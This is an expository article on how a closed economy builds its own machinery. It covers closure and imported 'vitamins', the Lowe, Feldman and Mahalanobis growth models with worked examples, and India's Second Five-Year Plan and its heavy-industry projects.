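# Building the machines that build machines in a closed economy

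## What it takes for an economy to make its own machines

Capital goods are goods that firms use to produce other goods, such as machines, factory buildings and power plants. Most countries buy some of their machinery abroad. A closed economy, which neither imports nor exports, has to build all of its own machinery, including the machines that build other machines. The world as a whole is a closed economy. A single country comes close to being one when other countries refuse to sell to it, or when it runs short of foreign exchange, the foreign money it earns mostly from exports and uses to pay for imports.

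Soviet economists in the 1920s and Indian planners in the 1950s studied how an economy could make its own machines, and in 1980 a NASA team sketched a lunar factory that would copy itself. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated that output could double about once a year if machines did all the work using American industry's 2017 methods. All of this work raises the same two questions. Does the economy have to close the loop, making every input to its machines itself, and how much does closing the loop slow growth? The usual measure of growth speed is the doubling time, the time a productive system takes to double in size, which is about 0.69 divided by its continuous yearly growth rate. The doubling time is about three and a half years at 20% annual growth and about 23 years at 3%.

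### The plants behind a lathe

A machine tool is a powered machine that cuts or shapes metal into parts, including parts for other machines. A lathe, for example, spins a piece of metal while a cutting edge removes the excess. Machine tools have hundreds or sometimes thousands of parts, according to *Machine Basics*, an introduction for beginners. Most machine tools stand on either a casting, which is metal poured into shape at a foundry, or a box-like frame of welded metal.

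Each part of a lathe requires another plant. The encyclopedia article *Machine Tools* traces the metal that the foundry remelts back to a primary mill, then to a smelter, and finally to the mines that supply the smelter's ore and fuel. The bearings are hardened steel, which a specialized plant grinds to fine tolerances. The motor needs copper wire and stamped steel sheet, and the electronic controller needs chips. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of machines that could copy themselves, Freitas and Merkle (2004) cite the many tons of equipment needed to make a few ounces of microchips. All of these plants contain machine tools, or machines whose parts were made with them, so making a lathe depends on already having machine tools.

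Economists record such chains in an input-output table, which shows what each industry buys from every other industry to make its product. Carter and Leontief (1969), in *The Position of Metalworking Industries in the Structure of an Industrializing Economy*, a paper for the United Nations, used one that covered 81 American industries in 1958. Dividing an industry's purchases by its output gives the amount of each input it needs per unit of output, such as the coal, ore and scrap needed per unit of steel. These ratios can also be used to calculate indirect requirements. Making more cars takes more steel, making that steel takes more coal and ore, and mining those takes a little more steel. If making a dollar's worth of steel used up 20 cents' worth of steel, delivering a dollar's worth would take $1.25 of steel output, the sum of 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 and so on. Doing the same sum for 81 industries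 at once takes a matrix calculation.

An ordinary input-output table understates the importance of machine makers because it covers only what each industry uses up during the year. Carter and Leontief found that American metalworking industries sold few parts and materials to anyone but one another. But when they counted the equipment already in each industry's plants, they found that metalworking had supplied more than 42% of the country's durable capital. Construction was the only other major supplier.

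That equipment has to exist before the output does. Carter and Leontief assumed a one-year construction lag (the delay between committing materials to a new plant or machine and its first output). They then traced how output at other metalworking plants would have to change over the preceding nine years to supply an extra dollar's worth of electrical equipment. In principle the changes go back indefinitely, but the earlier ones were too small to matter.

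### Why machine tools are special

Machine tools help to make their own replacements, and the economist Adolph Lowe built a theory of growth around that fact. In *Structural Analysis of Real Capital Formation*, Lowe (1955) argued that tracing a product back through its stages of production would never lead to labor and raw materials alone, since each stage uses machines that other machines made. He therefore treated machine tools like herds and crops, which renew and multiply themselves out of the existing stock.

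Most machine-tool builders prefer to make the parts for new machines on their own machines, partly because doing so tests the product and impresses customers, according to Cutting Tool Engineering's *Exploring mother machines*. Gear Technology's *The Tin Woodman and Mother Machines* quotes an operator's saying about a well-known make of milling machine, "You can make a Bridgeport on a Bridgeport," but explains that this is shorthand for the machine's versatility and not literally true.

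A machine tool can hardly reproduce itself alone. A milling machine cuts metal, but it does not smelt iron, pour castings, wind motors or generate electricity. Lowe specified that machine tools reproduce themselves only in combination with one another and with labor and materials. The system that can copy itself is therefore a whole set of plants, from mines to chip factories.

Engineers who design self-copying factories describe how complete a set of machines is by its closure, the share of its own parts, materials and energy that it can make. At full closure, that share is 100%. Engineers distinguish several kinds of closure, based for instance on whether the system can make its parts at all and whether the parts arrive fast enough. The things a growing system needs but cannot make are its outside inputs. Writers on self-copying machines call such parts "vitamins", after the nutrients that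 people must take in because their bodies cannot make them. Freitas and Merkle expect the vitamins of an early space factory to include ball bearings, microelectronics and precision instruments, and they cite studies of space manufacturing that put attainable closure at 90–96%.

Full closure is certainly possible at some scale. Freitas and Merkle repeat an argument that the factories of the United States must together be able to make more factories, since that is where the existing ones came from. The argument does not strictly hold for a country that imports machinery and parts, but it holds for the world.

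It is much harder to say how small a set of plants would be enough. Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, begun in 1918, took in ore, coal and rubber from Ford's own mines and plantations and, by Freitas and Merkle's account, made nearly every part of a car. To copy itself, the complex would also have had to make blast furnaces, presses and lathes. Each machine added to fill a gap has its own parts, some of which the complex may also be unable to make.

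### Inputs that everything needs

Some gaps in what an economy can make matter far more than others. Bearings go into every product, machine tools included, either directly or through other goods. An economy without them cannot make lathes, motors or trucks, and before long it cannot make anything that those help to produce. A lack of television factories only leaves consumers without televisions, because televisions are not used to make machines.

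Lowe's model uses a similar division, with three groups of output: equipment that makes equipment, equipment that makes consumer goods, and consumer goods. Lowe noted that some products, including coal, steel and even certain machine tools, belong in more than one group.

The model also gives the relative size of the groups in an economy that only replaces what wears out. Let *k* be the value of capital per unit of yearly output and *d* the fraction of capital that wears out each year, both the same in every industry. Replacing worn equipment takes a share *kd* of all output and leaves 1 − *kd* for consumers. Of the replacement equipment, a share *kd*(1 − *kd*) of all output goes to the plants that make consumer goods, and the remaining *kd* × *kd* goes to the equipment makers themselves.

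Suppose that capital is worth three years' output and that 5% of it wears out each year, so that *kd* is 0.15. Consumer goods are then 85% of output, equipment for making them 12.75%, and equipment that makes equipment only 2.25%. Fast growth has to start from that last 2.25%, which Lowe called the bottleneck of any rapid expansion.

Whether making machines requires food depends on who does the work. Human workers need to eat, so in an economy that relies on them, food goes indirectly into every lathe, and Lowe's equations accordingly treat consumer goods as maintaining the workforce. If machines did all the work, food would serve only consumers and would have no effect on the maximum growth rate, which is the fastest steady growth of an economy that makes all its inputs and reinvests all its output.

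### When part of every machine comes from outside

An economy may make most of each new machine but have to get a fixed share *m* of the machine's value from outside. If the outside supply is worth *E* a year, the economy can complete at most *E*/*m* of new machinery a year, however productive its own industry is. If nothing wears out and the existing capital is worth *K*, capital can therefore grow at a yearly rate of at most *E*/(*mK*).

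Capital cannot keep growing faster than the outside supply. If it did, *E* would keep shrinking relative to *K*, and the ceiling on growth, *E*/(*mK*), would fall toward zero. If the supply is constant, the economy adds the same amount of machinery every year. If the supply grows, its growth rate becomes the economy's long-run growth rate.

In an invented example, a country has capital of 100 and export earnings of 6 a year, which rise 3% a year. It spends all the earnings on machine parts, and imported parts make up 30% of each new machine. At the start the country can complete 6/0.3 = 20 of new machinery a year, so its capital grows at 20%. Completions then rise by only 3% a year, more slowly than the capital stock, so capital growth slows. After *t* years, with continuous growth, capital is 100 + (20/0.03)(e^(0.03*t*) − 1). The table compares this country with one whose export earnings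 stay at 6 and with one that makes everything at home and keeps growing at 20%.

| Year | Capital, constant earnings | Capital, earnings growing 3% a year | Growth rate, earnings growing 3% a year | Capital, everything made at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 20% | 100 |
| 10 | 300 | 333 | 8.1% | 739 |
| 20 | 500 | 648 | 5.6% | 5,460 |
| 30 | 700 | 1,073 | 4.6% | 40,343 |

The importing country's growth rate keeps falling toward 3%. Its factories still work properly and could build more machines, but they lack the last 30% of each one.

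Wear tightens the limit, because replacement machines also contain imported parts. Carter and Leontief thought that perhaps 60% of American purchases of capital goods went to renewal and modernization. If 5% of capital wore out each year in the country with constant earnings, its capital would never exceed 400, because at that level the 20 of machinery it completes each year would only replace what wore out.

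The most important assumption is that the imported share is fixed. Lowe defended fixed proportions as a description of the short run, when an industry has to work with the equipment it has and a loom cannot be used to make steel. Over decades, engineers redesign machines and firms learn to make parts they used to import, but a single improvement does not lift the limit. If the country cut the imported share from 30% to 15% and stopped there, its capital would eventually be about twice as large as it would otherwise have been, but it would still be growing at 3%.

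Capital grows faster if the imported share of each machine keeps falling. If that share shrank by 5% of itself every year, the machinery that each year's earnings could complete would grow at 3 + 5 = 8%, and in the long run so would capital. After 30 years, imports would make up less than 7% of each machine. Once the share stopped falling, growth would start to slide back toward 3%.

Carter and Leontief worked through a version of this with many industries, using American production recipes and Indian patterns of consumption and trade. They assumed that household consumption grew 4% a year while exports and imports grew 3%. Metalworking output had to grow faster than 4% because metal goods made up a large share of imports, and domestic plants had to meet a rising share of demand.

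How to measure closure, the share of what it needs that an economy or factory makes itself, depends on what limits the supply of the rest. It is a share of value for a country short of foreign exchange, but closer to a share of weight for a factory on the Moon, since rockets have to carry the missing parts. Freitas and Merkle note that a factory with 96% closure by weight would need only a twenty-fifth of the shipments. But chips and precision instruments are light and expensive, so the same factory could look much more dependent on imports when measured by value.

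This does not apply to outside help that an economy can do without. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2 Transition Dynamics* models a sector that makes all its own inputs and also receives investment from the surrounding economy. The extra investment shifts the sector's path up or down but does not change its long-run growth rate.

### What closing the loop can cost

The last column of the table is too favorable to the closed economy because it assumes that the country can make the missing 30% of each machine at home without slowing down. Countries usually import parts because foreigners make them better or more cheaply. A chip factory or bearing plant that serves one modest economy may stand idle for much of the year, and building it takes machinery and skilled people away from other work. *How Competitiveness Can Be Achieved* cites 1990 research by the economists Grossman and Helpman for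 the view that a closed economy ultimately grows slowly. Trade lets countries specialize, produce at larger scale and draw on research done elsewhere.

If closing the loop cut its growth from 20% to 12%, the country in the example would catch up with the importing country after ten years and then pull ahead. At 8%, it would take about 29 years to catch up. Below 3%, it would never catch up.

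## Feldman's model: machine-making plants before consumer goods

In an economy that builds its own machines, planners have to decide how many of them to use for making more machines. G. A. Feldman, an electrical engineer at Gosplan, the Soviet state planning agency, studied that decision in a report to the agency, *National Income and Its Growth* (Feldman, 1928). He asked how fast the population's consumption could grow, given the division of the country's capital between industries. He concluded that faster growth requires a larger machine-making sector, even though building it leaves fewer new machines for consumer-goods plants at first.

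The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis independently arrived at the same model in 1953, and India's planners soon adopted it. Ellman (2018) writes in *Fel'dman, Grigorii Alexandrovich* that economists regard Feldman as the father of the "heavy industry first" strategy of development. In *Shiftable Versus Non-Shiftable Capital*, Weitzman (1971) credits the American economist Evsey Domar's 1957 essay *A Soviet Model of Growth* with showing why Feldman's model mattered and how it related to modern growth theory.

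### The two sectors

One sector makes machines and other capital goods, and the other makes consumer goods. The simplest version of the model makes these assumptions:

- The economy is closed, so it can install only machines that it has made.
- Capital cannot move between the sectors. In Feldman's example, nobody can build a rolling mill with a weaving loom, or weave cloth on a rolling mill.
- Capital is the only scarce input. Plants can find as many workers and as much raw material as they need.
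- A unit of capital yields the same output each year, however much capital the economy already has.
- The government can decide where new machines go and can hold consumption to whatever the consumer-goods plants produce.

Feldman divided the economy differently from Marx, who had separated producer goods from consumer goods and so put a cotton plantation on the same side as a steelworks. Feldman treated cotton growing, spinning and weaving as stages of a single process that ends in cloth, and put them all in the consumer sector. That sector also replaces its own worn equipment, so it could carry on by itself forever, but it could not grow. The other sector supplies whatever adds to the economy's capital, along with replacements for obsolete equipment.

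Machine output grows at the rate *ab*, where *a* is the share of new machines that the machine-making sector keeps and *b* is the yearly output of machines per unit of capital in that sector. If this year's output is *M*, the sector keeps *aM* machines. Each of these adds *b* to next year's output, so output rises by *abM*, from *M* to *M*(1 + *ab*). Output grows by the same proportion every year after that.

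The consumer sector gets the other (1 − *a*)*M* machines. If each of them yields *r* units of consumer goods a year, consumption rises by (1 − *a*)*rM*. Adding up these increases over *t* years, starting from consumption *C* and machine output *M*, gives

*C* + (1 − *a*)*rM* × [(1 + *ab*)^*t* − 1]/(*ab*).

Raising *a* cuts the consumer sector's share of the machines, (1 − *a*), but makes the number of machines to be shared grow faster.

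### Thirteen years of lower consumption

Suppose machine output is 10 a year, consumption is 90 and each unit of capital yields 0.3 a year in either sector. The machine-making plants then hold about 33 units of capital and the consumer-goods plants hold 300. The 10 machines all add to capital, because they exclude replacements for worn-out equipment.

If the machine-making plants keep one third of the machines, their output grows at 1/3 × 0.3 = 10% a year. The consumer sector gets 6.7 machines in the first year, which raise consumption by 2. If the machine-making plants keep two thirds, their output grows at 20% a year, but consumption rises by only 1 in the first year. After *t* years, consumption is 70 + 20 × 1.1^*t* if they keep one third and 85 + 5 × 1.2^*t* if they keep two thirds. The table also shows the case where they keep one tenth, their share of the capital at the start.

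| Year | Consumption, one tenth kept | Consumption, one third kept | Consumption, two thirds kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 1 | 93 | 92 | 91 |
| 5 | 104 | 102 | 97 |
| 10 | 121 | 122 | 116 |
| 13 | 132 | 139 | 138 |
| 14 | 136 | 146 | 149 |
| 20 | 163 | 205 | 277 |
| 30 | 218 | 419 | 1,272 |

If the machine-making plants keep two thirds of the machines they make, consumption stays below what it would be if they kept one third for 13 years, and then overtakes it. The shortfall is largest in year 8, at about 6% of consumption. Cumulative consumption catches up in year 18. Consumption never falls on either path. Even if the plants kept every machine, consumption would stay at 90 while their output grew by 30% a year.

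The length of the wait depends on the shares kept and on the productivity of machine making. The starting size of either sector and the productivity of the consumer-goods plants do not change it, because they affect both paths in the same proportion. This is easiest to see in continuous time, with new machines starting work at once, which is how Domar and Srinivasan (2001), in *Trade, Development, and Growth*, wrote the model. The wait is then about 11 years. If capital in machine making yielded 0.15 instead of 0.3, it would be 22 years. If every new machine took two years to start producing, the 20% growth rate would fall to about 15%.

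The model does not show which path is better. In *Contributions to Indian Economic Analysis*, a survey of Indian work on planning, Bhagwati and Chakravarty (1969) point out that Mahalanobis left the choice open, noting only that it depends on how far ahead the planners look. They think planners would also have to decide how much consumption today is worth relative to consumption later, and how much capital to leave at the end of the plan.

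The model differed from other growth theory of the time in its treatment of saving. In the better-known Harrod–Domar model, growth equals the share of income that people save times the productivity of capital, and the economy can turn any amount of saving into machines. In Feldman's model, the capacity of the machine-making plants limits how much the economy can invest. If households in the example cut their consumption from 90 to 70, machine output would still be 10, and some of the consumer-goods plants would stand idle. Planners can raise the savings rate only gradually, by building more machine-making capacity. Bhagwati and Chakravarty show that when capital is equally productive in both sectors, the share of each year's extra output that the economy saves is exactly *a*.

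### Feldman's two theorems

Fonseca lists two theorems under Feldman's name in *Grigorii Alexandrovich Fel'dman, 1884-1958*. One links an economy's growth rate to the relative size of its two capital stocks. For everything to grow at a rate *g*, the economy needs new machines worth *g* times its whole capital stock each year. The machine-making plants produce new machines worth *b* times their own capital each year. The growth rate is therefore *b* times the machine-making plants' share of all capital. In the example, that share is a tenth, which supports steady growth of 3%.

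According to the other theorem, an economy must divide its new machines between the sectors in the same proportion as its existing capital to keep growing at a given rate. If a tenth of its capital is in machine making and it puts a tenth of its new machines there, it continues to grow at 3%. If it raises that share of new machines to one third, machine output grows at 10% from the start. Consumption grows by only 2.2% in the first year, but its growth rate approaches 10% as the machine-making plants' share of capital approaches one third.

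No economy of this kind can grow faster than *b*, since at that rate it would have to use all its capital to make machines. Feldman also found that the gains from industrialization shrink as it proceeds. Growth is half the maximum when the two sectors have equal capital, two thirds when machine making has twice as much as consumer goods, and four fifths when it has four times as much. Feldman considered it hardly worthwhile to raise the ratio above two.

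Feldman advised planners to make full use of the consumer-goods plants they already had, then of the machine-making plants, and only then to raise the machine-making plants' share of capital. Despite his reputation, he did not want them to begin by building machine plants. Running an existing plant for two or three shifts a day takes more working capital, such as stocks of materials, but no new buildings or machines.

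Feldman illustrated the savings with an economy that grew at 8.1% and had one unit of capital in machine making for every five in consumer goods. Doubling its growth rate by enlarging the machine-making sector would take new capital equal to 30% of the consumer sector's capital. Getting almost twice as much out of the existing machine-making plants would have nearly the same effect and take only 4% of that capital. Getting 8.1% more out of the consumer-goods plants would take 1.6%, but this comparison is too generous because the gain would speed up growth for only one year. Keeping growth high would require getting another 8.1% out of those plants every year.

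A year later, in *The Analytical Method of Constructing Perspective Plans*, Feldman (1929) applied the equations to the Soviet Five-Year Plan, which was meant to raise the growth of national income from 7.5% to about 17% a year. If capital kept yielding about 0.45 a year, the country would have to invest far more of its income. He calculated from the plan's figures that investment would jump from 24% to 44% of consumption in one year and later reach 72%. If the yield rose to around 0.75, consumption could stay high throughout, and for the first two years the country would have spare capital it could sell abroad. *From Fel'dman to Mahalanobis in Economic Planning* (1965) counts Feldman's attention to existing plants among the reasons the Soviet model was better than the Indian one.

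### If capital can move

The case for building machine plants early depends on capital being unable to move between sectors. Suppose the country in the example wants to invest 30 a year instead of 10. If capital could move freely, the country could switch 67 units from consumer goods to machine making. Consumption would drop at once from 90 to 70, and the economy would grow at 9%. The country would have no reason to build machine-making capacity in advance, because it could create that capacity whenever it chose to save more.

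If capital cannot move between sectors, the country can only change the balance between them by building new machines. Weitzman describes the best policy for planners who start with too little capital in machine making and value consumption at every date. They put all new machines into machine making until the economy can invest the share of output they want, and then expand both sectors at the same rate.

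In the continuous-time version of the example, with a 30% target, this route puts all new machines into machine making for four and a half years. Consumption stays at 90 while machine output rises from 10 to about 39. Everything then grows at 9%. By year 20 consumption is 363, compared with 218 if the machine-making plants had kept one third of the machines throughout and 358 if they had kept two thirds. Weitzman warned that results are much harder to catalogue once the economy has more than one machine-making sector.

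Weitzman's main subject was the large part of an economy's capital that serves both sectors. Railways can carry building materials as easily as flour, and a power station can supply a metalworking shop or a shoe factory. Giving the machine-making sector more freight service and electricity has the same effect as moving capital there. He therefore added a third sector for freight, fuel, chemicals, electricity and other inputs that both sectors need.

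Planners could use these shared inputs to raise machine output quickly, but the consumer-goods plants would lose their power and materials and some would stand idle. If shared inputs account for half the cost of consumer goods, freeing one rouble's worth of them means giving up two roubles' worth of consumption. Weitzman considered a country that invested only 5% of its output and wanted to invest 30%, and found that the switch was not worthwhile even then. By the same formula, it would be worthwhile only if the country initially invested less than about 4%.

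Weitzman concluded that Feldman's account is not literally true but "probably makes a good parable". He based that judgment on numbers he said were rough, and he assumed that planners care about consumption in the meantime. A government that cared much less about it, such as in a war, would divert trains and electricity sooner.

### If exports can buy machines

Foreign trade is another way around the problem. If a unit of cloth sells abroad for the price of a machine, the country in the example can export 20 of its 90 units of consumer goods, import 20 machines, and install 30 machines this year instead of 10. Its weaving mills can then supply machines through trade just as well as machine-making plants can.

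Mills that export cloth may even supply machines faster than machine-making plants do. If a unit of cloth bought 1.2 machines, a unit of capital in weaving would bring in 0.36 machines a year, compared with 0.3 in machine making. If the country put two thirds of its new machines into export mills, its supply of machines from those mills would grow at 24% a year instead of 20%, and it would have no reason to build machine-making plants.

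Srinivasan extended the model to two kinds of consumer goods and two kinds of machines, and allowed the country to trade within one group at a time. Trading one consumer good for another made people better off but left the long-run growth rate unchanged. Trading one kind of machine for another raised the growth rate, because the country could specialize in the machines it made best and so get more equipment from each unit of capital in the sector. In this version of the model, protecting the machine-making sector from foreign competition does more harm than protecting consumer goods, contrary to what many readers took from Feldman.

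Some evidence from outside the model supports this. *Capital Goods Imports and Long-Run Growth* (1995) compared countries over 1960–85 and found that incomes grew faster where imported machines made up a larger share of investment, especially in developing countries. But such comparisons are weak evidence of cause. Srinivasan, though a supporter of open trade, distrusts them partly because growth may also affect the factors meant to explain it. For example, a country whose exports are booming grows quickly and can also afford more foreign machines.

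Trade removes the problem completely only if the country can sell more without lowering its prices, as Bhagwati and Chakravarty note. Suppose that it exports 10 units of cloth in exchange for 10 machines, then doubles its exports to 20 units. If the price of cloth falls by a fifth, the extra 10 units bring in only 6 more machines, and if the price falls by half, they bring in none.

### If export earnings do not grow

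Sen and Raj (1961), in *Alternative Patterns of Growth under Conditions of Stagnant Export Earnings*, considered a country that has fixed export earnings and must decide what to buy with them. They added a third level to Feldman's two by separating the machines that make consumer goods, such as looms, from the machines that make machines, as Lowe had done.

Suppose a country has 10 a year to spend on imports, and each unit of equipment yields 0.3 a year of whatever it makes. If the country imports consumer goods, they add a constant 10 to yearly consumption. If it imports looms, each year's purchases add another 3 to yearly consumption, which therefore grows in a straight line.

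If it imports machine tools and uses them to make looms, it makes more looms every year, and the extra consumption grows with the square of time. If it instead uses half of the machine tools' output to make more machine tools, growth becomes exponential. The table shows the extra yearly consumption in each case, assuming new equipment starts work at once.

| Spent every year on | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 |
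|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer goods | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Looms | 15 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Machine tools that make only looms | 11 | 45 | 180 | 405 |
| Machine tools, half of whose output is more machine tools | 7 | 40 | 322 | 1,690 |

From the fourth year, importing looms gives more consumption than importing consumer goods. Importing machine tools that make only looms gives more than importing looms from the seventh year, and making some machine tools at home gives more still from about year 12. With fixed export earnings, the case for machines that make machines is therefore strong for a country that can wait that long. The case also depends on the new machine tools containing no imported parts, because such parts would again tie growth to export earnings.

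Critics also doubted that export earnings were fixed. Cohen (1964), in *The Stagnation of Indian Exports, 1951–1961*, found that world markets for India's exports were expanding while India's share of them shrank. Cohen traced the loss to rising Indian prices and to a government that put other goals ahead of exports. Bhagwati and Chakravarty add that Mahalanobis had simply assumed a closed economy, and that the argument from stagnant exports was close to an after-the-fact justification. If a government can raise export earnings by changing its policies, it should compare what it would give up by doing so with the years of lower consumption that machine plants require.

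### Feeding the machine makers

Another objection is that people who build machines need food and clothing long before those machines produce any. Economists call the things workers buy with their pay "wage goods". Wage goods are never scarce in the simple model, because it has an unlimited supply of workers and leaves out what they live on.

The example looks much worse once it includes what the machine makers consume. Suppose that making one unit of machines takes 0.5 units of wage goods. At the start, the machine makers and their families consume 5 of the 90 units of consumer goods, leaving 85 for everyone else. If the machine-making plants keep two thirds of the machines, total consumption after *t* years is 85 + 5 × 1.2^*t*. The machine makers consume 5 × 1.2^*t* of that, so everyone else's consumption stays at 85. If the plants keep one third, everyone else's consumption grows, reaching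 70 + 15 × 1.1^*t* after *t* years.

In general, if a unit of machines takes *w* units of wage goods and capital is equally productive in both sectors, keeping more than 1/(1 + *w*) of the machines in the machine-making plants eventually leaves less for everyone else. This limit lowers the economy's maximum growth rate from *b* to *b*/(1 + *w*), or from 30% to 20% in the example.

Defenders of the model can reply that the new workers were already consuming food before they were hired. Where farms have many underemployed people, someone who leaves for a machine plant may hardly reduce the harvest. Only the additional consumption then counts, such as what workers buy with the higher wages needed to attract them to town. If they already consumed 0.4 of the 0.5 units, *w* would be 0.1 and the maximum growth rate about 27%. But the food still has to be transported to them in town, and the relatives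 who stay behind may eat it instead.

The Indian economists C. N. Vakil and P. R. Brahmananda used the same idle workers to argue for a different plan. They treated food as the most important capital and wanted to use it to put underemployed farm workers to work on construction. They recognized that some of the food might never reach those workers. Bhagwati and Chakravarty object that Vakil and Brahmananda assumed labor could make capital goods without equipment. If the workers need machines, the country has to make or import them, which is the problem Feldman started from. Workers also need goods other than food, such as cloth, and if the cloth mills have no spare capacity, the country has to build more. Vakil and Brahmananda also did not measure how many workers were idle.

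Feldman accounted for wage goods in his 1928 article, where the consumer sector sets aside part of its output for the additional workers in machine making. He concluded that the machine-making sector could keep growing faster than the consumer sector only if the consumer sector gave up a rising share of its output or got more out of its plants. In the example where two thirds of the machines are kept, the machine makers' share of consumer goods rises from under 6% at the start to 39% in year 13. A government has to collect that share from farmers and other workers through taxes, prices or force.

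A country can also import the food. Bhagwati and Chakravarty note that Vakil and Brahmananda's reasoning could justify doing so to employ more people in building capital. But if export earnings are fixed, spending them on wheat leaves less foreign exchange for machine tools. Food aid avoids that conflict for as long as other countries provide it.

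## India from the Second Five-Year Plan to today

India's planners faced this choice between importing food and importing machines throughout the 1950s and 1960s. Mahalanobis (1965), in *Statistical tools and techniques in perspective planning in India*, used fertilizer to explain his reasoning. India's population was growing by about 9 million people a year, and each year's increase needed another 1.5 million tons of grain annually. The extra grain needed over five years came to 22.5 million tons, because the people added in the first year still had to eat in the fifth. He compared four ways to supply it.

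| What India would import | Foreign exchange needed | How far ahead to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Grain | about $2,000 million over five years | about a year |
| Fertilizer to grow the grain at home | about $700 million over five years | two or three years |
| Equipment for a new fertilizer factory every year | about $250 million over five years | about 10 years |
| Equipment for a plant that makes fertilizer machinery | under $100 million, once | 12 to 15 years |

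Each imported factory would take about $50 million of foreign exchange. If the machinery plant needed no imported parts, it would save the foreign exchange spent on building it by the time it had equipped its second factory.

The American economist Robert Dorfman objected that Mahalanobis had not accounted for how people would eat during the ten or twelve years before the first Indian-built factory produced any fertilizer. By Mahalanobis's own figures, importing grain for twelve years of population growth would cost about $10.5 billion, while importing fertilizer instead would cost about $3.7 billion. Mahalanobis replied that India was not waiting, because it was already importing grain, fertilizer and fertilizer factories. He said it had spent perhaps $2 billion on them in fifteen years, so another $100 million for a machinery plant was a small addition. The French economist Maurice Allais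 remained unconvinced.

Mahalanobis conceded that the policy might not suit a small country. He thought India could eventually use 25 to 30 million tons of ammonium sulphate a year, the output of 33 to 40 factories of the size he had in mind. A machinery plant that equipped one factory a year would have orders for more than thirty years. A small country would run out of orders much sooner, and its plant would then stand idle.

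His impatience came partly from an earlier decision about steel. In 1949 the planners nearly chose to build a million-ton steelworks, but they dropped the project after a survey put current demand at no more than 1.5 million tons, of which existing works could supply about a million. Demand then rose quickly. Mahalanobis calculated that India spent about $2,000 million on imported steel over the next ten years or so, whereas the imported machinery for the plant would have cost $150 million. This comparison overstates the plant's value, because by his own estimate it would have made a little over $100 million worth of steel a year and so could have replaced only part of those imports. Even so, its output would have covered the cost of the imported machinery in less than two years of production.

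### From the model to the plan

In March 1955 Mahalanobis produced a draft "plan-frame" for the Second Five-Year Plan (1956–1961). He used his two-sector model, the same as Feldman's, to choose what share of investment should go to making capital goods. He looked for a share that would let national income grow by about 5% a year, and settled on about a third.

The two-sector model could not show how many people would find work, so Mahalanobis built a version with four sectors. The 1991 Project, an online history of Indian economic policy, lists them as capital goods, consumer goods from factories, goods from households and small workshops, and services. The household sector included farming. He published the calculation later in 1955 as *The Approach of Operational Research to Planning in India*, in the statistical journal *Sankhyā*.

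For each sector, he estimated how much yearly income a rupee of investment would add and how much investment it took to employ one more person. He then set three targets: total investment of Rs 5,600 crores (a crore is 10 million, and Rs 100 crores was then worth about $210 million), income growth of 5% a year, and 11 million new jobs. With a third of the investment already assigned to capital goods, only one division of the rest among the other three sectors would meet all three targets.

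| Sector | Investment, Rs crores | Yearly income added per rupee invested | Investment per new job, Rs | New jobs, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital goods | 1,850 | 0.20 | 20,000 | 0.9 |
| Factory consumer goods | 980 | 0.35 | 8,750 | 1.1 |
| Farm, household and workshop goods | 1,180 | 1.25 | 2,500 | 4.7 |
| Services | 1,600 | 0.45 | 3,750 | 4.3 |

Capital goods got the most money but supplied the fewest jobs, so household production with simple tools was supposed to make up the difference. Mahalanobis called this combination a dual strategy. Heavy industry would build up the country's capacity to make machines, while cottage industry would supply consumer goods and give work to people who were idle for much of the year.

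The Japanese economist Ryutaro Komiya pointed out in 1959 that Mahalanobis's solution was inefficient by the model's own figures. Moving Rs 100 crores from factory consumer goods to household production would add Rs 90 crores of yearly income and about 290,000 jobs. Household production also yields more income and jobs than services for the same investment. Giving it all the money not meant for capital goods would, in the model, create about 16 million jobs instead of 11 million and raise yearly income by about Rs 5,060 crores instead of 2,900. Mahalanobis's method could not reveal this because it involved solving for an allocation that met the targets exactly, rather than for the best one.

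Nobody would want an economy that made only farm and workshop goods, but a planner can't rule it out without knowing what people will buy, and the model did not include demand. Katano, in *Some Characteristics of Professor Mahalanobis' Growth Model*, described this as the most important criticism of the theory and credited it to the economists Shigeto Tsuru and Amartya Sen.

Both models also left out foreign trade. Mahalanobis wrote that a shortage of foreign currency made it impossible for India to go on importing machinery. In the plan document, the planners expected export earnings to stay low because tea, jute goods and cotton cloth, which brought in nearly half the total, all faced growing competition abroad. They expected exports to rise substantially only after industrialization had made some progress. Cohen's later finding that India was losing its share of growing markets suggests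 that the planners took too much of the problem as given.

The models' influence on the plan is uncertain. Eckaus (1967), in *Planning in India*, wrote only that they "may have been influential". The detailed program was a collection of projects that committees of officials had screened one at a time, some of them left over from the First Plan. Eckaus found no explicit mechanism for coordinating the sectors. But the broad division of investment followed the draft. Mahalanobis later put the share that went to capital goods at 36%, slightly more than he had proposed.

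### Where the money and the machines came from

The government presented the plan to Parliament in May 1956. It aimed to raise national income by 25% in five years and investment from about 7% of national income to 11%, according to India Before 91's *Second Five Year Plan Before Parliament* (1956). Planned public spending was Rs 4,800 crores, or about $10 billion.

| Public spending | Rs crores | Share |
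|---|---|---|
| Transport and communications | 1,385 | 29% |
| Social services | 945 | 20% |
| Irrigation and power | 913 | 19% |
| Industry and mining | 890 | 19% |
| Agriculture and community development | 568 | 12% |
| Other | 99 | 2% |

Under the Second Plan, industry and mining received about five times as much as in the First, but transport received about 50% more than they did. Steelworks need railways to bring ore and coal, and railways are among the shared inputs that Weitzman later added to Feldman's model. The plan's categories do not match the model's sectors, because part of the spending on railways and power stations would count toward capital goods in the model.

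The largest industrial projects were three state steelworks, each designed to make about a million tons of steel a year. All three used foreign equipment and designs. The Soviet Union supplied the works at Bhilai, which made rails and other heavy products. West German companies led by Krupp and Demag supplied Rourkela, which rolled sheet and plate, and a group of British companies supplied Durgapur, which made lighter sections and billets. Millennium Post's *Economic Planning Series* counts the three steelworks among the plan's achievements.

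A steelworks is a capital good, but it does not make machines. In 1958 the government founded the Heavy Engineering Corporation at Ranchi, in eastern India, so that the country could equip its later steelworks itself. The company had three plants. The Soviet Union designed and equipped one that built heavy machinery, such as blast-furnace and rolling-mill equipment. Czechoslovakia supplied the other two, a foundry and forge for large castings and a plant for heavy machine tools. The complex was meant to make enough machinery each year to equip a new million-ton steelworks. Part of the money came from a twelve-year Soviet loan of $125 million. India signed the loan in November 1957, as Time's *India the Flabby Giant* reported.

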